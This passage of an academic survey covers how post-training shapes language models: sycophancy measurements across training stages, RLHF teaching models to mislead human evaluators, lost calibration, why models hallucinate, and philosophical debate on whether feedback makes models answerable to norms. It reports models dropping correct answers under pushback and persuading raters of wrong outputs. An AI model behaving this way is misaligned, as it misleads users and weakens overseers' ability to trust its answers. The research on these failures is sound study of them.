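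These results bear on the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which format to use with people. Critics replied that on many tasks, models keep improving through a lot of further training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) expresses the claim more precisely in terms of how long a program is needed to get a given performance out of a model. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, post-training made the same strong performance available with a much shorter program. This helps anyone using the model, even if the ability was there before.

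### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, even when they are wrong. To look for its origin, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed Anthropic's data on which of two answers people found more helpful. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a regression to people's choices. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs.

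A small preference of this kind could have a large effect, because the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{\text{bonus}/\beta}$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the effect from biased comparisons through a biased reward to a more sycophantic model, and calls the earlier evidence for it mostly observational. The bias may also be narrower than it first appeared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzes three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate.

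In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. They used three tests, each scored as a percentage. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often a model choosing between two options sides with a user who has described their views. The social test measures how often a model validates the user, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

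| Test | Model | Base | Supervised tuning | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
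| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. On opinions and social advice, most of the increase came earlier, during supervised tuning. OLMo 3's largest gain after supervised tuning was on opinions, and it came in the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

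Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning isn't the main cause. That seems right for these models, but human preferences may still have contributed, because the example answers used in supervised tuning may come from chat models that those preferences had already shaped. All three developers also used direct methods like DPO rather than the original RLHF procedure.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also finds the beginnings of sycophancy in a base model, where some attention heads already carried an opinion stated in the prompt towards the answer. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest of these heads, from 0.051 to 0.116, and left the heads that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. The post-trained model therefore had much the same access to the right answer, but the stated opinion influenced it more.

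### Convincing people without being right

People who rate answers can also reward mistakes they don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with an imperfect reward to answer questions and write programs. The models learned to persuade evaluators even when their output was wrong.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a perfect reward, given only when an answer was correct or a program passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the reward didn't encourage better explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they weren't sure.

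### Loss of calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests on trivia and maths, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Tuned models often weren't, and were typically overconfident.

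Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to the next-token loss. If a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining makes such adjustments when they are easy to learn.

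This requires the model to predict its own likely answers well before it starts writing. It usually can't when it has to work through a maths problem first, and base models that wrote out their reasoning were badly calibrated on maths. They were underconfident on school maths because their most common answer was almost always right but many samples gave a different one.

Reward training gives a model no similar incentive to stay calibrated. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each question, assigns its preferred answer a probability of 0.7, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If you sample its answers, 58% will be correct. If reward training makes it always choose its preferred answer, 70% will be correct, although it has learned nothing about the questions. It will also appear 100% certain of every answer.

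In one comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the version with supervised tuning were better calibrated than the version tuned with DPO. But supervised tuning can also do harm. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports how far models' outputs were from a distribution that the prompt asked for, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to match it. For OLMo 2, this distance was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

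Reinforcement learning can preserve calibration if developers reward it. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness. They were well calibrated when the reward was based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome.

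### Why a calibrated predictor makes things up

Calibration doesn't prevent hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that a good predictor of text can be expected to produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know".

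Birthdays are a good example because nothing else about a person predicts the date. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model can at best spread its probability over the calendar, so any date it picks will almost always be wrong. A model that matches human writers will still pick one, because people who write *She was born on* nearly always give a date next.

You can estimate how often a base model will get birthdays wrong by counting the birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. According to the theory, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

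The general result compares writing with judging. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $m$ is the share of statements that this method misjudges, then

$$\text{error rate in writing}\;\ge\;2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. For birthdays $|V|/|E|$ is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures how much the total probability of the accepted statements differs between the model and the text, which is a kind of miscalibration. If $\delta$ is also small, a model that misjudges 10% of the statements must make errors in nearly 20% of what it writes. A model that always writes "I don't know" avoids errors, but its $\delta$ is close to 1, because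 people rarely write that.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it doesn't depend on models copying people's mistakes. It applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of text, not just next-token prediction. A perfect predictor of error-free text would make no errors, but training one would require far more text than anyone could collect.

Post-training could teach models to answer "I don't know" when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several prominent tests that give no credit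 for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA and SWE-bench. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. With a three-point penalty, the threshold would be 75%.

This part of the argument, about incentives, is less certain than the theorem. It doesn't measure how much developers' pursuit of test scores contributes to hallucination. But models rewarded only for correctness are overconfident, which shows that the same incentive has this effect when it is part of training.

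### Rewards from checkers

Flattery doesn't affect an automatic checker, and the checker can reject two bad answers when a human rater comparing them would have to prefer one. But checkers work only where a computer can test the result, and a model can get full reward for a correct final number even if its reasoning was faulty.

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new inferential ability or only makes it use existing ability more reliably. The dispute is largely about a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will probably fail the first time, but has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

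*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama and Qwen base models with versions trained directly from them by reinforcement learning, in which automatic checkers scored the answers. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes correct answers more likely but narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

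With enough attempts, a model could reach a right answer by luck. To check for this, the experimenters read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school maths questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and at least one solution had sound reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25, with sound reasoning for 23.

Even so, pass@k can favour the base model simply because its answers vary more. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the base model gets 58% of questions right on the first attempt, 79% in two attempts and 99% in ten. The trained model always gives its most probable answer, so it stays at 70%. The base model overtakes it by trying both answers, although both models have the same information. Long maths solutions are much harder to guess, but the crossing of the two curves doesn't by itself show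 that training removed an ability.

Pass@k with a large k is also a generous test of what a model could already do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve about one such problem in 1,000 on the first attempt, but 63% of them with 1,024 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will solve 90% on the first attempt. The base model could already get each step right some of the time, but we wouldn't normally say that someone who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can do this kind of problem. Training with checkers can therefore add a lot of inferential competence in the ordinary sense, even if Yue and colleagues are right about where the solutions come from.

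### Combining old skills

In reply to Yue and colleagues, some researchers argue that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which models seemed to do this, but says it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) cautions that earlier evidence for this came only from artificial tasks with strings of text. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for their final outputs improved on several tests of this ability. In such tests, a model that knows "walk and jump twice" and "turn left and run" might have to carry out "jump twice and turn left".

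*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a controlled study that trained three small models on data-structure tasks, using either single operations or sequences of them. Training on single operations often improved those operations but didn't reliably help with sequences, so combining skills seems to need its own training. However, the models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't show what the same training would add to a base model.

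Results from longer practical tasks also suggest that training recombines skills. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), researchers tracked 60 low-level skills before and after reinforcement learning in models that work by typing commands into a computer. They found that the training mainly changed which skills the models used together and for which tasks.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) most directly challenges the claim that training can't extend a base model's range. Its method improved Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models on the first attempt and over 256 attempts. But the method gives the model guidance from a teacher on problems it can barely solve or can't solve, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the guidance introduced. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can acquire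 new ways of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's solutions. The wider range may therefore come from the teacher, with the checker's rewards making the new solutions reliable.

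## Whether feedback makes a model answerable to norms

A person who makes a false statement has made a mistake, and other people can hold her responsible for it. A base model that outputs the same statement may have done what training rewards, if that is what people usually write. Some philosophers think human feedback makes a model answerable to norms, because raters judge the model's own answers and training adjusts the model to fit their judgements. Whether they are right depends on what it takes to be answerable to a norm, a standard by which an utterance counts as correct or incorrect rather than usual or unusual.

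### What a speaker takes on by asserting

Robert Brandom's influential account, which builds on the work of Wilfrid Sellars, explains meaning through inference instead of representation (*Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, 2018). A sentence gets its meaning from what counts as a reason for it, what it is a reason for, and what it rules out. This resembles Piantadosi and Hill's conceptual role theory, but Brandom's roles concern what else a speaker who accepts a sentence *ought* to accept, whether or not she does.

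On this account, to assert something is to commit yourself to it. Suppose Mia says that the spoons in the drawer are clean. This commits her to there being cutlery in the drawer, even if she hasn't thought about it, and she can't consistently add that the drawer is empty. If Arthur asks how she knows, she owes him a reason, such as that she washed them this morning. A good reason entitles her to the claim. Her assertion also licenses Arthur to rely on it and repeat it, and if someone challenges him, he can refer them to Mia.

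Brandom calls keeping track of all this "scorekeeping". Arthur's score for Mia includes what she has committed herself to and which of those commitments she is entitled to. If he finds egg on a spoon, her commitment stands but her entitlement is in doubt, and she has to explain the egg or withdraw the claim. Mia keeps her own score, which may differ from his because she hasn't seen the egg. Understanding her assertion means knowing what it commits her to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it.

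Logical words let people say that one claim is a reason for another. A child can treat "it's a spoon" as a reason for "it's cutlery" before she can use "if". Once she can say *If it's a spoon, it's cutlery*, other people can dispute the inference itself.

### What is usual and what is correct

How often people write something does not show whether it is correct English, since "definately" is a common misspelling and *The manatee borrowed my whisk* is a correct sentence that hardly anyone has ever written.

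Past behaviour also fits too many rules to settle what is correct. The simple walrus questions fit both the linear rule and the hierarchical one. If any pattern that fitted those examples counted as the norm for questions, *Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?* would be as correct as the alternative, because it follows one of the two patterns. Brandom therefore rejects attempts to reduce norms to regularities or dispositions. He thinks such reductions may leave no room for the difference between what people do and what they ought to do.

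People wrote much of the text in a corpus while trying to get things right and holding one another to that standard. Writers check facts, editors correct grammar, and readers complain about mistakes. This is partly why text contains so much information about grammar and entailment. The theorem about the random truth-teller, for example, depends on a speaker who never says anything false.

The finished text contains many corrections, such as errata and replies like "No, that was Gödel", though it doesn't systematically mark which sentences were mistakes. A good predictor learns to predict these corrections too, so a base model can learn a great deal about people's norms. But the only standard its training applies to the model itself is how much probability it gave to the token the writer used, whether or not the writer was right.

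### Feedback as sanction

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that feedback gives chatbots a standard of correctness. They start from the claim that training ties a model only loosely to the world. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the corpus with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably say that apples are rainbow-colored. They conclude that truth for a chatbot can't consist in matching the facts, and that it has to be settled through the model's interactions with people.

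Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback in RLHF as a sanction in Brandom's sense. On their account, the raters' preferences and the reward model trained on them determine which of the model's sentences are correct. They extend this to feedback from other models, where no person takes part. They leave open whether a language model reasons with concepts, which Brandom requires of anyone who gives and asks for reasons.

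Brandom is wary of reducing norms to natural facts, and training is a physical process. Arai and Tsugawa reply that participants in a practice follow its norms, while an observer can describe the same practice as a set of dispositions.

RLHF does bring people's judgements of better and worse into training, where pretraining mostly has only the text those people produced. But preferring one answer is different from judging the other incorrect. Suppose a model is equally likely to give two true answers, one plain and one friendly, and raters choose the friendly one 73% of the time. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta=1$, the probability of the plain answer falls from 0.5 to 0.27. It would fall by the same amount if raters had chosen the friendly answer at that rate because the plain one was false. Someone who challenges a speaker disputes a particular claim and asks for a reason, but a rater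 who only gives a low score does neither.

Raters can also be wrong together. Arai and Tsugawa accept that people can easily distort the truths a model learns. But if the raters' preferences *make* an answer correct, there seems to be nothing to distort. When all the raters share a misconception, the account implies that the model is correct to repeat it. Brandom's scorekeeping seems to handle this better, because entitlement to a claim is always open to challenge. Even if 40 contractors agree, someone else can still show that all 40 were mistaken.

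Another difficulty is timing. The raters' judgements change the model only during training, and developers normally fix its parameters before releasing it. If a user shows that an answer was wrong, the model may withdraw it in that conversation and then give it to the next user. A person's upbringing ends too, but other people go on holding her to what she says, and she can lose their trust. (Developers can collect complaints and train the next version on them, although this is closer to revising a textbook than to making a speaker take something back.)

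### Who keeps the score

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that people do all the scorekeeping. People assess a model's outputs when they enter a conversation, but the model takes on no commitments and doesn't assess anyone else's. On this view, only the people who receive an output enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable for it, and its standing depends entirely on what people do with it. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, for example, the passenger can sensibly demand the money from the airline but not from the chatbot.

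Fenoglio thinks this would remain true of much more capable models. Some models can predict their own behaviour, or report on concepts that experimenters have planted in their activations, though very unreliably. Fenoglio accepts these findings but denies that they show commitment, because commitment is a position in a practice. To hold it, you have to be open to challenge and sanction, and bear the consequences of losing your entitlements. No amount of good behaviour can show that a system has this position, just as knowing a lot of law doesn't make someone a judge. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system this position.

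No experiment could refute this view, and Fenoglio says this is deliberate. It is plausible as an account of accountability, since a company can have obligations without a mind if the law treats it as obligated. RLHF doesn't give a model that status, however much it improves the model's answers.

A statement can be incorrect even when nobody is accountable for it, as when an anonymous leaflet gives the wrong date for an election. If being answerable to a norm means only that people can assess the output as right or wrong, a base model's output seems to qualify without any human feedback. RLHF doesn't seem to be enough if the model itself must owe reasons and bear consequences.

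### Whether a chatbot can give its word

Several philosophers think chatbots make assertions. In 2020, Freiman and Miller compared two identical airport announcements, one made by an employee and one by a computer. They asked why only the employee's should count as an assertion when passengers learn from both in the same way.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that people learn from chatbots the way they typically learn from one another. When someone tells you something, they give you their word as part of a cooperative exchange. Language models may be more like a reliable clock, which lets you know the time only by indicating it, though Almotahari doesn't insist on the comparison.

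The argument that present chatbots can't assert anything depends on what Almotahari calls discursive respect. A speaker has this respect if they are disposed to give their partner's goal in the conversation its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Someone who benefits from it in a joint project and doesn't return it is mooching. So if chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe them the same. Almotahari holds that we don't owe them this, and concludes that present chatbots lack discursive respect. They therefore can't be cooperative speakers, and so can't assert anything. The argument also raises doubt about whether they know what their sentences mean, although Almotahari doesn't claim to settle that.

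Almotahari would deny that RLHF creates discursive respect, even though raters reward answers that serve the user's goals. On this view, a model with real discursive respect would have a moral claim on us, and present models have none. But someone convinced that chatbots do cooperate could use the same reasoning to conclude that we owe them something. Almotahari also deliberately uses "assertion" in a narrow sense, for a particular way of transmitting knowledge, so chatbots might still assert things in a looser sense.

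### Following norms without owning them

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2025) takes a position between these views by separating norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility. A system is norm-sensitive if it can track linguistic norms and adapt to them, and norm-responsible if it can treat its claims as commitments and answer for them. Leighton thinks language models are highly norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible at all.

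When a model answers that Paris is the capital of France, users can infer that Paris is in France, and the model can adjust its answer if someone corrects it. Leighton thinks this is enough for real participation in language. Critics who follow Grice say a speaker must also intend the listener to believe something, partly because the listener recognises that intention. Leighton replies that a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without such an elaborate intention.

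Norm-sensitivity doesn't begin with human feedback, since White and Arase's base models were already good at judging whether sentences were acceptable.

However, a model may give way to an objection without tracking a norm. In the pushback test, models often abandoned correct answers. A speaker who tracked entitlement would withdraw a claim when an objection undermined her reasons for it, and otherwise stand by it. A better test would compare how often a model gives way to good objections and to empty ones made in the same tone.

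Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that norms of use are sufficient for meaning, so there is no further problem of connecting a model's words to things. The psychologist Stevan Harnad posed this "symbol grounding problem" in 1990, comparing a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Gubelmann traces the problem to the theory that the mind computes with symbols in an inner language. Such symbols need something to give them meaning, whereas public words already have conventions for correct use. The problem would arise for language models only if they also used an inner language, or if meaning were a mapping from words to things, and he rejects both assumptions.

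He also extends the octopus story by having the octopus tap a second cable, between two islanders who are world-class experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. The octopus could then give A good advice, despite never having seen a stick. Anyone who thinks something is still missing has a philosophical worry rather than a complaint about the octopus's performance.

This would explain how a model's sentences can have meaning without any human feedback, because the norms belong to the language. But it doesn't make the model answerable to those norms, just as a printed sign isn't answerable to them. The norms for "spoon" also include applying the word to spoons and not to whisks. A text-only model can't do this when it would have to look at the object, so the gap in referential competence remains even if the grounding problem is resolved.

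### Functions that come from feedback

Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, distinguishes accountability for a claim from reference, because a model may refer successfully and still produce falsehoods. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, connect reference to a norm by holding that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it.

Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire because it doesn't have the function of indicating it. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex to detect edges, so if one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there. To account for such errors, some theories of representation require a history of selection or learning as well as a causal link to the world.

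Language models get their information through human text. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this indirect route is a problem, since people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. It is harder to explain how a model's states get functions that concern the world. Next-token prediction gives the model the function of predicting tokens, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. They argue that RLHF adds the function of producing true statements, because raters reward truthful answers. A false answer then counts as a failure, however often the model gives one. Similarly, a prey animal's states can have the function of detecting predators even though the animal may often react to predators that aren't there.

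Søgaard lists Coelho Mollo and Millière among those who think only chatbots refer, but their 2023 text is more cautious. They call models without RLHF "less obvious candidates" for reference, but suggest that a prompt can give even a base model a task that concerns the world, at least in some domains. They do not claim that models understand language or perform speech acts.

It isn't clear that RLHF gives a model the function of telling the truth. Training rewarded the answers raters preferred, including false ones that seemed true to them. One reply is that developers wanted truthful answers, and an instrument can have the function of measuring something even if it does so badly. But then the function comes at least partly from the developers' aims. Automatic checkers may be a better source of that function in the few areas where they work, because whether a program runs doesn't depend on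 a rater's opinion.

Patrick Butlin, the other philosopher Søgaard associates with this position, made his 2021 argument without relying on RLHF. He imagined a future medical chatbot that asks about symptoms and recommends treatment. To do this well, it would probably have to represent things like skin and rashes. GPT-3's only function was to continue text, so he thought it needed to represent only words and their patterns. Using GPT-3 for other purposes wouldn't give its states new content, because those uses had played no part in shaping it.

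Butlin argues that such a chatbot could share people's concepts by deferring to them. If it calls a marker-pen drawing a tattoo and the user corrects it, it should change how it uses the word. Søgaard replies that base models defer in a similar way, since training adjusts them to the usage of the people who wrote the text.

### Two identical models

Søgaard's main objection to giving chatbots special status is a thought experiment. Developers copy a base model and put the copy through feedback training, but it already performs so well that training changes none of its parameters. If only chatbots refer, then only the trained copy's words refer, even though the two models are identical. If people then shared copies of both models online, and copies of those copies, only the ones descended from the trained copy would understand language, which Søgaard finds absurd.

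The exact solution would almost never equal the starting model in practice. By the reweighting formula, the two are equal only if every possible answer to a prompt gets the same score. But the objection only requires that this be possible.

Externalists can answer that history matters only where it had an effect, so feedback that changed nothing gave the copy no new function. Butlin's account already implies this, because for him a purpose counts as a function that can fix content only if it helped give the thing its form. Søgaard replies that two models could then differ in one parameter out of a billion, at the hundredth decimal place, and only one would understand language.

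That reply seems weaker than the original objection. One day doesn't turn a child into an adult, but children and adults still differ. A change at the hundredth decimal place would also have practically no effect on how truthful the answers were, so it would be odd to say the change gave the model the function of telling the truth.

In Søgaard's second case, two companies train copies of the same model, one to be non-sexist and the other to be socialist, and the resulting models happen to be identical. He asks whether the same output would mean different things from each model. An externalist who thinks words inherit their reference can say no, because both copies got their words from the same corpus.

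Externalists can also accept that the chatbot's words refer and the original's don't, as they would for the identical networks trained on Wikipedia and on ant trails. This is reasonable for reference but harder to accept for understanding, because people expect understanding to make a difference to what someone can do, and the two models can do exactly the same things. The objection is therefore more of a problem for Butlin, who was writing about understanding, than for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who claim only that a model's states and outputs can be about the world.
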